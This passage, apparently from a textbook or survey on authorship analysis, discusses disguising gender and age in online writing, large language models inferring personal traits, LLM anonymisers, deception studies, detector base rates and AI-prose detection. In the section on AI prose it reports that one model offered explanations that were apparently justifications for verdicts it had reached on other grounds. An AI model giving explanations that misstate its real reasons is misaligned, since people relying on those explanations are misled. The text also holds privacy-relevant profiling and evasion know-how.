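Reddy and Knight's program changed "The girls who work there are wonderful" to "The dudes who work there are sublime" to make a woman's review look as if a man had written it. One objection to such tools is that they reproduce stereotypes of how men and women write. Bamman and colleagues give this objection some empirical support. When they grouped Twitter users by vocabulary alone, many groups consisted mostly of one gender, but some of these groups used words in ways that contradicted that gender's overall pattern. Users whose gender the classifier got wrong also tended to have fewer friends of their own gender. Bamman and colleagues argue that two fixed gender categories give a misleading picture of how people express who they are.

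Reddy and Knight accept that two labels may not describe people's gender accurately, but they use two because they presume that most classifiers do. On this view, the program models what a classifier associates with women and doesn't describe any particular woman. This is a good defense of the method, because people have to know that a classifier treats "yummy" as a sign of a female writer before they can stop it from doing so.

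The answer is weaker once the text is public. Other people read the review too, and if thousands of women used the program, future classifiers would learn from its version of how men write. Aiming for 50%, which leaves the classifier uncertain, would avoid much of this, because a writer could replace "yummy" with "tasty" without adding "dude". It would also suit people who fit neither label.

### Language models that infer traits from content

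Classifiers that count words miss most of what a sentence implies, but *Beyond Memorization* (Robin Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that large language models can infer it. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for this unusual way of turning across traffic. The comment doesn't name a city, and nothing about its style is peculiar to Melbourne.

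Staab and colleagues gave the models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of residence. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. The answer key came from people who had read the profiles, so these figures measure agreement with human judgment, not with confirmed facts. GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took far less time, which makes it practical to profile everyone on a site.

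ParChoice or Reddy and Knight's program could rephrase this complaint and still leave in the mention of the hook turn. Ordinary anonymisation tools, which look for names, addresses and similar details, also left enough clues for the models to use.

In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, first released in 2024, the same group then used language models for defence. One model infers the writer's traits from the text and explains which passages led to each inference. A second model rewrites those passages, usually by making them more general, so that the commuter might simply be waiting to turn. The first model then analyses the new version, and the cycle repeats. The method hid traits better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful. In a 50-person study, readers also preferred its versions.

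This cycle resembles Mutant-X's, with a language model in place of the random forest. Like Mutant-X, it protects the text only against inferences that its own model can make. An analyst with a stronger model may find a remaining clue, such as a local brand of bread or the date of a school holiday.

That matters more in late 2026 than it did when these papers appeared. Current models reason much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, and many can search the web to check a clue, so 85% probably understates what an analyst can now achieve. Anonymisers improve with the models too, but Alice benefits only from the one she uses before posting her letter. She can't change the copies Bob has saved, and he can analyse them again with every new model.

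Reversing a classifier's wrong guess reveals little about traits such as city or occupation, because ruling out one city leaves hundreds. These traits can still be hard to hide, because the clue may be part of the message. An anonymiser can change "my second maternity leave" to "some time off" in a complaint about overtime, but not in a letter about how the company treats mothers.

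## Pretending to be someone else in online chat

A woman who wants her restaurant review to read as if a man wrote it can run it through the paraphrasing tool ParChoice before posting it. In a live chat, however, she has only a few seconds to reply, and the other person can ask questions meant to expose her. She also has to convince that person she is a man, not just hide that she is a woman.

### The Turing Game

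In 1999 Joshua Berman and Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech released a free chat program called the Turing Game. In a "male game", every contestant claims to be a man, though some may be women. The other players act as judges, questioning the contestants by text and rating each one from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (convincing), starting from a default of 5. Afterwards the contestants reveal their real gender. Within a year 11,158 people had played, and 973 of their 2,212 games were about gender.

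*Assessing Gender Authenticity in Computer-Mediated Language Use* (Herring and Martinson, 2004) analysed 39 of these games, with 38 female and 35 male contestants and 1,622 messages. It classified the topic of every question and answer as stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. A question about the gap of a spark plug counted as male, and one about birth control as female.

For 14 of the games they also counted stylistic features that earlier research had linked to gender. Apologies, emoticons, hedges such as "sort of" and phrases such as "I think" counted as female. Swearing, insults and words such as "always", "must" and "of course" counted as male. The percentages in this table come from their counts.

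| | Men claiming to be men | Women claiming to be men | Men claiming to be women | Women claiming to be women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the stereotype of the claimed gender | 69% | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| Share of style features that were "female" | 52% | 59% | 70% | 67% |
| Words per message | 15.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Average rating | 4.49 | 4.47 | 5.00 | 4.16 |

The first row shows the clearest result. Contestants talked about the topics people expect of a man or a woman, and the impostors did so as often as everyone else. The judges' questions encouraged this. In female games, 68% of the questions were on stereotypically female topics.

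Herring and Martinson also conclude that contestants kept the sentence-level habits of their real gender, but their counts give this little support. Across all the games, "female" features made up 62% of the men's total and 63% of the women's. The share differed more by the gender that contestants claimed (56% in male games and 68% in female ones), although that difference was not statistically significant.

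Only message length separated real men from real women, and mostly in games where players claimed to be men. Even this difference may not reflect an unconscious habit, because players had told Berman and Bruckman that men write shorter messages, and the women who claimed to be men wrote the shortest of all. These women may have been acting on a mistaken belief about men.

Excluding ratings of exactly 5, the judges were wrong about 25 of 47 contestants (53%), no better than guessing. Men who claimed to be women got the highest average rating and women who told the truth got the lowest, but with so few contestants these differences could easily be due to chance.

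In the male games, content seems to have swayed the judges. The top-rated contestant in each game gave stereotypically male answers 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The winners also wrote shorter messages, so the judges apparently shared the players' mistaken belief that men write shorter messages. In the female games, stereotyped answers gave no advantage. Herring and Martinson suggest that people are more aware of stereotypes about women, and that some judges may have asked about clothes as a trap.

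### Cues that a player can control

Herring and Martinson explain these results with a distinction from Judith Donath's work on online identity. Some signals are hard to fake because they take a lot of effort to produce, such as lifting a heavy weight to show strength. Others take almost no effort, such as wearing a bodybuilder's T-shirt. A nickname like "BillieBoy" or a remark about cars is a signal of the second kind, because anyone can think of one in the middle of a conversation.

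Habits such as how often someone softens a statement are harder to fake because people are barely aware of them. A player would have to know that the habit exists and which way to change it, then keep it up while typing quickly. Judges tend to miss these habits too. They can recognise a stereotype at once, but during a conversation few people notice how often the other person writes "might" or "maybe".

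The idea is plausible and fits some details of the games. Nearly all the swearing and sexual language occurred in male games, and most of the thanks, apologies and emoticons in female ones. A player can easily remember to add these. Hedging phrases and words such as "always" turned up in every kind of game. But Herring and Martinson didn't test individual features, so their data can't fully confirm their explanation.

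They also warn that a game attracts people who enjoy playing with stereotypes, and that judges who know there may be an impostor are more suspicious than people in an ordinary chat room.

### Email and short statements

In 2000 M. Hills, a student at the University of Otago, studied gender disguise in email, which gives writers more time than chat. Hills asked people to persuade an email partner that they were of the other gender without mentioning gender or hinting at it with phrases such as "my boyfriend". According to Herring and Martinson, the writers thought they had done well, but their partners disagreed. Hills found that the writers had overdone the stereotyped content, while their wording and sentence structure remained largely typical of their real gender.

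The partners' ratings are less damning. On a scale from 1 (definitely female) to 7 (definitely male), they gave the men posing as women an average of 3.80 and the women posing as men 4.33. Both averages are close to the midpoint of 4 and slightly on the side of the claimed gender, which suggests that the partners were more unsure than certain they were being deceived.

*Gender deception in asynchronous online communication* (Ho, Lowry and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger test, run as a game on Facebook. Each of the 134 players, mostly American students, wrote short statements on topics such as biking or ways to waste time. They next guessed the gender of the writers of two anonymous statements, then wrote statements in the style of the other gender. Over 413 records, 43% of the guesses were right.

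The players may have scored below 50% only because they took the statements at face value. Some of the statements were honest and some were posed. A player who believed all of them would be right about the honest ones and wrong about the posed ones, so if 57% were posed, that player would score 43%.

Women guessed better than men (48% compared with 39%). Men were more confident that they could imitate the other gender, but neither gender was significantly better at it, and motivation didn't help. The six factors that Ho and colleagues measured, including gender, motivation and confidence, together explained only 2% of the variation in who was deceived. They didn't analyse the language of the statements, so we can't tell from their study whether the writers' own habits still showed in what they wrote.

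Other experiments did find that readers can judge gender from the style of an email. But Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Savicki and colleagues in which men misled readers by writing in an untypical style. Readers judged men's gender correctly about 71% of the time when the men wrote in a style common in all-male groups, but only about 40% of the time when the men used a style common in all-female groups. An untypical style did not lower accuracy for women, whose gender readers judged correctly about 66% of the time in the male style and 55% in the female style.

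### Men who met each other as women

In the Turing Game, everyone knew that someone might be lying. Ford's doctoral thesis at Aston University, *Gender Disguise and Linguistic Identity Performance in Online Writings* (2021), examined conversations in which almost nobody expected deception. A third party had put pairs of men in contact through the dating app Tinder so that each saw a woman's profile in place of the other man's. Each man wrote as himself and believed he was writing to a woman.

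Of the 108 men, 107 showed no suspicion at the start. Many later worked out that their partner was a man, but only after explaining away many clues. When one man said he was male, his partner kept insisting that he was joking. Another pair tried to check whether the photographs were real. One of them was Filipino and the woman in his false profile happened to look East Asian, so his partner decided that the pictures must be genuine. Two others never found out, although one offered to do "the dad dance" during a hundred turns of flirting about dancing, poetry and Greek goddesses.

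Ford's explanation is that the men wanted a date. Someone who challenges every odd remark on a dating app risks losing one, so people cooperate and look for an innocent explanation. The profile had also led the men to expect a woman before they read any messages. A false profile may therefore help an impostor more than any change of style, since here it worked for men who hadn't changed their style to seem female.

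Ford compared the men's writing before and after they realised the truth. Swearing and terms such as "bro" were rare before and much more common afterwards. The same men were still in the same conversation, but their idea of who they were writing to had changed.

The thesis also examines a murder case in which a woman had written emails and posts as "Chris", a male CIA agent who did not exist. Ford compared these with a large collection of blogs by men and women. Of 15 features, 12 pointed to a female author. The other three (swearing, terms of friendship and stretched spellings such as "sooo") pointed to a man. This fits Herring and Martinson's idea better than their own counts do, because the writer had changed the features that are easy to think of and left the rest.

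The pattern did not hold everywhere. In another criminal case, a wife said that her estranged husband had sent reassuring messages from her phone while he held her captive, and he said that she had written them. The disputed messages totalled 188 words. Only five features clearly indicated the writer's gender, and three of them indicated a woman. Ford found no feature that reliably showed that a writer was disguising their gender. Even swearing and the use of "bro" were not reliable signs, because they mark an effort to sound male, and the men on Tinder made that effort without disguising anything.

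Hills, Herring and Martinson, and Ford agree that people find it easier to fake what they talk about than how they build a sentence. Their results differ on whether this helps anyone detect the pretense. Hills's partners had doubts, the judges in the Turing Game did no better than chance, and the men on Tinder mostly believed the profile. The level of suspicion differed between these settings at least as much as the writing did, and no experiment has separated the two effects by varying one and holding the other fixed.

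### Players who know each other for years

A false identity is harder to keep up among people who have known each other for a long time. *Detection of Deception in a Virtual World* (Collister, 2013) draws on the author's five years in a group that played the online game World of Warcraft together. Players rarely tried to pass as another gender, and the others usually found out when they did. When someone's writing raised doubts, the group typically turned to voice chat.

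However, an observer in such a group mainly learns of the deceptions that fail. One successful impostor told Collister about the deception long afterwards, and others may never have told anyone. This weakens the finding that most deceptions were discovered.

Some women in the group hid their gender without claiming to be men, because they expected strangers to harass them. They left out emoticons, kept their sentences short, withheld their opinions and didn't correct people who called them "he". Disguising their style by writing less gives an analyst very little to count. Other players took one man for a woman because he used smileys and often wrote "I think" and "I feel", although he wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

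### Adults who claim to be thirteen

Police officers sometimes pose as children online to catch adults who try to abuse them. In court, it can matter whether the suspect believed he was talking to a child. *I'm 13. I'm online. U believe me?* (Drouin, Egan and colleagues, 2018) tested how readily people believe an adult posing as a child. Sixteen students aged 19 to 38 played a 13-year-old called Amber or James in private chats with 262 adults. The students had no police training and were given only a short biography and the advice to "chat like a teenager".

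In some chats the students stated their age and gender, in some they added a photograph, and in others they gave only their school grade. A control group gave no such information. In every condition except the control, the partners' average estimate of the students' age was 13 to 14. When the students stated their age and gender, 83% to 88% of partners believed the age and 94% to 98% believed the gender.

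Almost all the partners said they relied on several cues, including style. The students used fewer long words and fewer analytic words than the adults they were chatting with, and those who used more analytic words seemed older. So style made some difference, but the control condition suggests that the stated age or grade mattered most, as the profile did on Tinder.

All the supposed teenagers in this study were adults. The study shows that people tend to accept a stated age, which is what the courts need to know. Without a comparison group of real teenagers, it can't show whether people could tell an adult from a real 13-year-old.

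*PJ vs IGDD Datasets*, an undated summary of unpublished work at Virginia Tech, compares two sets of chats. In one, adult volunteers from the group Perverted-Justice posed as teenagers to expose offenders. The other consists of Instagram conversations donated by real teenagers. The two sets differed greatly, and the volunteers wrote much like the offenders they were talking to. The summary gives no figures, and the chats came from different websites, so the change of website could explain part of the difference. If the result holds up, an adult posing as a teenager can convince an offender and still write so differently from real teenagers that a program with examples of both could detect it.

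Someone who keeps chatting does not necessarily believe the pose. Ford describes a case in which an officer posing as a 13-year-old girl mentioned being "at the office", and the suspect didn't remark on it. He said he had thought they were two adults playing roles, and Ford says the court in effect accepted this.

### Taking over a real person's identity

Impersonating a real child online is harder than inventing one, because the officer has to match the way that child already writes. In *Language and Online Identities*, a study of language in undercover policing, Grant and MacLeod describe operations in which the police have moved a child at risk to safety and an officer takes over the child's account to draw out the offender.

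The offender has already exchanged messages with the child, perhaps for months, so he can attempt verification by comparing the officer's writing with the child's. The partners in Drouin's study could only judge whether a stranger seemed about 13. The officer therefore has to imitate this particular child's greetings, spelling and emoticons, and remember what the two have talked about. If the officer has the earlier chats, copying greetings and misspellings is the easier part because they are visible in the text. The operation could end if the offender mentions a shared joke that the officer doesn't know about.

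Grant and MacLeod point out that the officer has to impersonate the child convincingly while collecting the details needed for an arrest. These aims can conflict, because a question that helps the investigation may be one the child would never have asked.

Nobody knows how often such impersonations fail. MacLeod and Grant, quoted by Ford, had no example in their data of an officer being found out. They think this is because an offender who realised the truth would stop writing. The World of Warcraft cases have the opposite bias, because the failures were the ones that came to light. Members of criminal forums are far more suspicious than people on Tinder and often accuse newcomers of being police, so results from students chatting with willing volunteers may not apply to these forums.

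### Programs that look for false identities

A program can count "maybe" in every message and isn't swayed by attraction, so it might detect what the judges in the Turing Game missed. Peersman and colleagues hoped for this when they built their classifier for Dutch posts on the site Netlog (see the section on gender and age) to find adults posing as adolescents. If a profile gave an age of 14 but the posts read like those of a 30-year-old man, a moderator could take a closer look.

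In one test, a classifier sorted posts into four groups: girls and boys under 16, and women and men aged 25 or over. It chose the right group 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It mistook 12% of the men's posts for an adolescent's, and about 12% of the girls' posts for an adult's.

Those men, as far as anyone knew, were writing as themselves. Single words worked best as features, including chat forms such as "grts" for greetings and "fotokes" for pictures. An adult who wants to pass as 14 can learn such words by reading a few pages of the site, so the classifier relies on the kind of cue that Herring and Martinson consider easy to fake. Peersman and colleagues left open how it would perform against a real impostor, and were working with the police to obtain chats from closed cases.

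For *Identity Deception Detection*, Pérez-Rosas, Davenport and colleagues (2017) asked about 600 Mechanical Turk workers to describe themselves and write about any topic, then to do both again while pretending to be an 18-year-old or 65-year-old man or woman. One man in his thirties posed as Ashley, a first-year nursing student who volunteered through her church.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the invented texts to identify each writer's real gender. Some writers had kept their own gender and pretended only to be a different age. The last column gives the score for always choosing the more common answer.

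| Texts by people claiming to be | Words and word pairs | Parts of speech | All features | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 82.7% | 64.5% | 83.1% | 60% |
| Men | 87.0% | 66.8% | 87.7% | 61% |

Parts of speech, which reflect how someone builds a sentence, were only about five percentage points better than always giving the same answer. Words did far better. This is possible even if content is easy to fake and sentence structure is hard to disguise, because a classifier can learn from the fakes themselves. If men who invent a woman choose different stereotypical details from women who invent one, those details help show whether the writer is a man or a woman.

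People who pose as someone else in online chat show signs of exaggerating the persona. When men posed as women, words for women were about three times as prominent as in their honest writing, and words for family about twice. When older people posed as 18-year-olds, internet slang was more than five times as prominent. This exaggeration may convince a human judge, but a program trained on hundreds of similar invented personas can recognise it.

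The classifier also distinguished invented texts from honest ones with an accuracy of about 87%. This was easier than it sounds because the writers averaged about 34 and were describing people of 18 or 65, so words such as "freshman" and "retired" would often be enough. An impostor on a dating site also doesn't supply an honest self-description for comparison.

### Why chat is harder

Each worker in that study wrote at least 800 characters, or roughly 150 words, in a given role. Posts on Netlog averaged 12 words and symbols, and messages in the Turing Game averaged 14 words. Someone who hedges once every hundred words will usually send several messages that short without hedging. A program can combine many messages, as it can when it tries to identify an author, but a moderator who wants to prevent harm may not have time to wait for them.

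People who spend time on the same site pick up the same slang, so adults and teenagers there write more alike than they would elsewhere. The slang keeps changing, and a classifier trained on last year's posts may mistake a teenager who uses new words for an outsider. Peersman and colleagues found that frequent retraining would be practical, because training on only 1,000 posts per age group instead of 10,000 lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points when telling children under 16 from adults of 25 and over. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of an adult who learns the new words too.

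What someone writes in a conversation depends partly on the other person. The judges' questions steered the contestants towards shopping or cars, and the men on Tinder wrote differently once they knew they were talking to a man. A program that reads only one side of a chat may mistake these adjustments for signs of a false identity. To avoid this, it would have to learn how people of each gender and age write to each kind of partner, which requires much more data than learning how they write in general.

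A reference text would help, because the program could then compare the suspect with a particular person rather than an average. When Ford compared the posts by "Chris" with the woman's own writing, 14 of 15 features matched, up from 12 in the comparison with bloggers in general. In the disputed phone messages, five of eight features matched the husband's known writing. But a stranger in a chat room has no verified writing to offer. Even the studies rely on what people said about themselves. The contestants in the Turing Game, for example, announced their own gender at the end.

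The most serious gap is in the training data, which came from ordinary Netlog users and from Mechanical Turk workers paid to spend a few minutes on an invented character. Someone who has kept up a false identity for a year has had time to learn which details arouse suspicion and has a strong reason to avoid them. Researchers can get chats by such people mainly from police files, so the available examples come mostly from those who were caught.

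Language models could help both detectors and impostors. A model that can infer someone's city from a remark about traffic could also flag someone who claims to be 13 but mentions the office, which a program that counts words would miss. But an impostor can have a model write the messages. Those messages would lack the habits that Herring and Martinson hoped would give people away, and a detector trained on human impostors would be looking for the wrong signs.

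### Fifty deceivers among a thousand users

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most people in a chat room are who they claim to be. Herring and Martinson cite logs from six chat rooms in which people presenting themselves as another gender accounted for fewer than 5% of the signs of gender. Ho and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of men and 11% of women said they had lied about their gender online, but those figures include anyone who had ever done it.

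Suppose that 50 of a site's 1,000 users are deceivers, and that a detector correctly classifies 80% of the deceivers and 80% of the honest users. It flags 40 of the 50 deceivers and 190 of the 950 honest users. Only 40 of the 230 flagged users, or 17%, are deceivers.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of deceivers among the users, $s$ the share of deceivers that the detector flags, and $t$ the share of honest users that it clears, then

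$$P(\text{deceiver} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}$$

The next table gives this probability for detectors that are equally accurate on both groups.

| Accuracy on both groups | 1% deceivers | 5% deceivers | 20% deceivers | 50% deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 16% | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 96% | 99% |

Experiments usually resemble the last column. In the study by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, half of the texts were invented, so with 87% accuracy, most alarms were justified. On a site where one user in twenty is a deceiver, about three in four alarms would be false at the same accuracy.

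The site could set a stricter threshold. If the detector flagged only 40% of the deceivers and 2% of the honest users, it would flag 20 deceivers and 19 honest users. About half of the flags would be correct, but the detector would miss 30 of the 50 deceivers.

Whether 17% is good enough depends on how the site uses the flags. A moderator who reads the chats of the 230 flagged users will come across 40 of the 50 deceivers while checking less than a quarter of the site's users. Peersman and colleagues intended their classifier for this kind of review. If the site closed all the flagged accounts automatically, it would remove nearly five honest users for every deceiver.

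Running a second program over the same messages would help less than one might expect, since it would tend to make the same mistakes. A different kind of evidence is better, such as the voice chat that the World of Warcraft players used. But with that check, women who had kept quiet about their gender to avoid harassment would have to reveal it to prove that they weren't deceiving anyone. The false alarms would fall most often on people who write unlike others of their age or gender, such as the man with the smileys.

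## Detecting that a text has been disguised, and recovering its author

Detecting that the anonymous letter was disguised is a separate problem from identifying its author. Bob could discover that someone put the letter through a translator and still have a hundred suspects. His classifier could also identify Alice despite the translation, in which case he may never notice the disguise. But detecting the disguise can help Bob identify the author, because he can then train his classifier to handle it.

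### Passages that people disguised by hand

Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, trained a classifier to recognise disguised writing regardless of who wrote it. They used writing by 68 people from the experiments on disguise by hand, including regular writing, disguised descriptions of neighbourhoods and imitations of McCarthy. The classifier labelled each passage as regular, imitation or obfuscation.

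They compared three feature sets: 707 Writeprints features, 20 features from research on lying (such as sentence length, tentative words and references to oneself), and the nine simple measurements from the earlier attribution experiments. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Features | Regular | Imitation | Obfuscation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writeprints | 98.0 | 85.0 | 89.5 | 96.6 |
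| From research on lying | 95.7 | 75.3 | 59.9 | 92.0 |
| Nine simple measurements | 94.5 | 48.0 | 43.0 | 89.0 |

The overall score of 96.6% is less impressive than it looks. The reported percentages imply six or seven regular passages for every disguised one, so a program that labeled every passage regular would be right about 87% of the time. The separate scores for each disguise are more informative. With the Writeprints features, the classifier found 83% of the imitations and 86% of the obfuscated passages, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the regular ones. As with false identities in chat, if only one text in a hundred were disguised, most of the texts it flagged would be regular.

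To find the most revealing features, Afroz and colleagues calculated an information gain ratio for each one:

$$\text{IGR}(C, f) = \frac{H(C) - H(C \mid f)}{H(f)}$$

Here $H(C)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, about whether a passage is disguised, $H(C \mid f)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the feature $f$ is known, and $H(f)$ is the entropy of the feature. Most of the highest-ranked features were function words. The top features included "she", "he", "herself" and "beneath" for imitations, and "near", "lots", "theres", "havent" and "alot" for obfuscated passages. Dividing by $H(f)$ favours rare words. A word that occurs in only five of 1,000 texts, all of them disguised, gets a high ratio but helps the classifier with just those five.

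### Disguise or assignment?

Many of these words could come from the assignment rather than the disguise, a problem the attribution experiments also had. A story told in the third person needs "she" and "herself", and a description of a neighbourhood needs "near". The missing apostrophes suggest text typed quickly for a few dollars. A classifier could therefore do well just by distinguishing the assignments from coursework.

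Afroz and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the classifier did equally well without the features tied to content, and that function words don't depend on the topic. But the rate of the function word "she" does depend on the topic, as the comparison of fiction by men and women suggested. The researchers also point out that attribution methods recognised the same writers across several topics, but this doesn't show whether the detector ignored a topic that all the obfuscated passages shared.

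Researchers could test the detector directly on the undisguised neighbourhood essays from the 2019 replication by Wang and colleagues. If it flagged these as obfuscated, it would be detecting the assignment rather than the disguise.

In the original study, Afroz and colleagues did run a partial test on other material, 33 winning entries from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. The entrants had chosen their own subjects. The detector trained on the McCarthy imitations recognised only 57.1% of the entries. The study doesn't report how many genuine passages by Hemingway and Faulkner the detector would also have flagged, so this figure is hard to interpret. A new classifier, trained on the contest entries and the genuine passages, scored 88.6% on the imitations. But telling Hemingway from a parody is a different task, and sometimes an easy one, because absurd content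 can give the parody away, as in the winning entry where a hunter kills nine penguins.

### A persona kept up for years

Thomas MacMaster, who wrote the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus", had much more practice than these participants. Since early 2006 he had posted in an online group about alternate history, both under his own name and as a Syrian-American woman called Amina Arraf. He opened the blog in Amina's name in 2010. Afroz and colleagues divided the blog into 248 passages of about 500 words.

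Their detector classified everything he had written in the group as regular, including the posts he wrote as Amina, and flagged only 14% of the blog. Afroz and colleagues attributed the 14% to random error. However, the detector had flagged just 1.5% of the regular passages in the main experiment, so 14% is high for random error. The rate may be higher only because a blog about Syrian politics is written in a different style from a term paper.

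Ordinary attribution did better on the blog. In the group, MacMaster had made the two styles so different that the classifier never attributed one of Amina's posts to him. His own posts had longer sentences and more adjectives and adverbs, while hers had more capital letters and more verbs such as "can" and "might". On the blog, the candidates were MacMaster, Amina and his wife, Britta Froelicher, who was also a suspect. The classifier attributed 54% of the passages to MacMaster, about 42% to Amina and only ten passages to Froelicher. Froelicher was a graduate student in Syrian studies, so more passages would probably have gone to her if the classifier had relied on subject matter.

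This result is weaker than it sounds, because the list had only three names and two belonged to the same man. Investigators already suspected MacMaster and Froelicher because of other evidence, such as an address on Amina's account and photographs from Froelicher's online album. Afroz and colleagues conclude that a writer with enough time can make a persona's writing read like normal prose, but will find it hard to keep up a separate style for years. The conclusion is plausible, though it rests on a single hoax.

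### False statements and changed styles

In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed the research on lying and found no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace independent of content. They define deception as trying to make someone believe a proposition that one believes to be false. The reported clues often contradicted one another. Five studies found that deceivers used "I" and other first-person pronouns more, and four found they used them less. In one experiment by Burgoon and colleagues, deceivers wrote longer and simpler messages than truthful people. In another, they wrote shorter and more complex ones, although that difference was not statistically significant.

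Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that the writer of a fake hotel review may say "I" often to sound like a real guest, or avoid it because they have no stay to describe. A classifier trained on one collection of fake reviews can work well on similar reviews, but it won't help detect a false alibi because it has learned only what people say when they invent a hotel stay.

This may be compatible with Afroz and colleagues' finding that features from research on lying also detected disguised style, although the two seem to contradict each other. Lies may leave no general trace because a liar can write exactly as usual, whereas many disguises may leave one because they have to change the style, even if every sentence is true. MacMaster both lied and disguised his style, by inventing events and writing in another voice.

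The features from lying research include sentence length, word length and pronouns, which would have changed with the assignment even if the writers had not disguised their style. This is also a simpler explanation for the features' success than any similarity between lying and hiding one's style.

Researchers disagree about how far a detector can generalise. Afroz and colleagues hoped to find a common signature of disguised writing. Gröndahl and Asokan, who count disguise as a kind of deception about authorship, expect each method to need its own detector. The poor result on the contest entries and the failure on the Damascus blog favour Gröndahl and Asokan's view.

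### Words that a language model finds improbable

Programs repeat their mistakes more consistently than people do, so machine edits should be easier to detect. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan looked for words that don't fit their surroundings. For example, a language model would assign a much lower probability to "wrench" in Mutant-X's "reputation management wrench" than to the original word, "toolbox".

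One detection method uses a language model, either GPT-2 or BERT, to calculate the probability of each word in its context. GPT-2 uses only the preceding words, while BERT uses those on both sides. The program then summarises these probabilities, for instance as the share of words in each probability range. A classifier learns to distinguish disguised texts from ordinary ones using these summaries.

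Suppose 15 words in an ordinary 500-word passage fall outside the model's 1,000 best guesses. If a program replaces 25 words, and 15 of the replacements also fall outside that range, the number of such words doubles. The detector can register this increase without knowing which words the program changed.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on essays and blogs disguised by Mutant-X and two of the PAN programs. They trained it on texts by five authors and tested it on texts by five others. This test avoids the main flaw of the 2012 study, because the disguised texts were edited versions of essays and blogs from the same collections as the ordinary ones. The table gives F1 scores. "Misattributed" means that the disguise also caused an attribution classifier to name the wrong author.

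| Disguised texts | Best detector with a language model | Method of Afroz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, all | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Essays, misattributed | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Blogs, all | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Blogs, misattributed | 0.83 | 0.71 |

On the essays, the best detector found about 40 of the 47 disguised texts and raised no false alarms on 268 ordinary ones. On the blogs, the best one found about 197 of 277, with about 35 false alarms among 1,900 ordinary posts. Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 combinations of language model, summary and classifier and reported the best for each collection. An analyst can't know in advance which combination will do best, so the median score of about 0.72 is a better guide to what to expect.

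The second and fourth rows are discouraging for Alice because the best detector did better on texts that had misled the attribution classifier, probably because edits that hide an author well also damage the sentences more. But detection rates differed greatly among the three programs. On average, the detectors missed 72% of the texts from Mutant-X but only 7% of those from the simplification program by Castro and colleagues, which won on safety at PAN.

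### Recognising the translator

Sometimes an analyst can also identify the program that a writer used. In *Translate Once, Translate Twice, Translate Thrice and Attribute*, Caliskan and Greenstadt (2012) tested Google's and Bing's translators and identified the right one for 91.13% of the translated texts, about as often as they identified the right author. Each additional translation by the same program left more traces of that program in the text, so Alice might make the disguise more obvious by translating her letter several times.

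Bob learns little about who the writer is from knowing that she used Google's translator, since anyone can use it. But he now knows which program to use when he trains his classifier.

### Human ideas in AI prose

A modern language model rewrites whole sentences and rarely leaves a word as odd as "wrench". A detector that looks for improbable words may therefore miss the disguise, but another kind of detector can look for typical AI prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well current language models recognize such prose. They gave each model a single document and asked it to judge separately who had come up with the ideas and who had written the prose.

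Alice's letter, after a language model has rewritten it, belongs to their category of human ideas in AI prose. The table shows how often each system classified the prose correctly in a sample of 860 documents, and the last column shows how it classified the ideas in that category. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a model that anyone can download, and ProseLens is a detector trained to recognise AI prose.

| System | Fully human: prose | Fully AI: prose | Human ideas in AI prose: prose | Human ideas in AI prose: ideas |
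|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% | 89.5% |
| ProseLens | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, would therefore probably detect both that a machine wrote Alice's sentences and that a person supplied the content. This ability is recent. On the same sample, average accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o in 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025, and 94% for Fable 5.2.

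The 81.2% figure may understate how easily these models detect a complete rewrite. Desai and colleagues counted a text as AI prose however lightly a model had edited it, and in the most lightly edited versions from one benchmark, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. However, the benchmarks cover rewriting and polishing in general, and a writer who tells the model to avoid typical AI phrasing might be harder to catch.

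False alarms are very rare on older text. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents that were certainly written by people. It flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled human, though some of these may contain AI prose.

The models also explain their judgments, but Bob shouldn't rely too much on the explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. On texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, it judged the prose correctly 35.4% of the time when it used this argument and 80.3% of the time when it didn't. But the date was apparently a justification for a judgment it had reached on other grounds, so Alice probably couldn't fool it by adding an old date. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, Opus 5.5 changed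 at most four of its verdicts on prose, no more than when they ran the same prompt again.

### When "rewritten by AI" narrows the list

What Bob gains from noticing AI prose depends on how many of his suspects would have used a language model. Suppose that $u$ of his 100 employees regularly write with AI, and that each of them is $r$ times as likely as any other employee to have an anonymous letter rewritten. If all 100 were equally likely to write such a letter in the first place, the probability for each regular user becomes

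$$P = \frac{r}{r\,u + (100 - u)}$$

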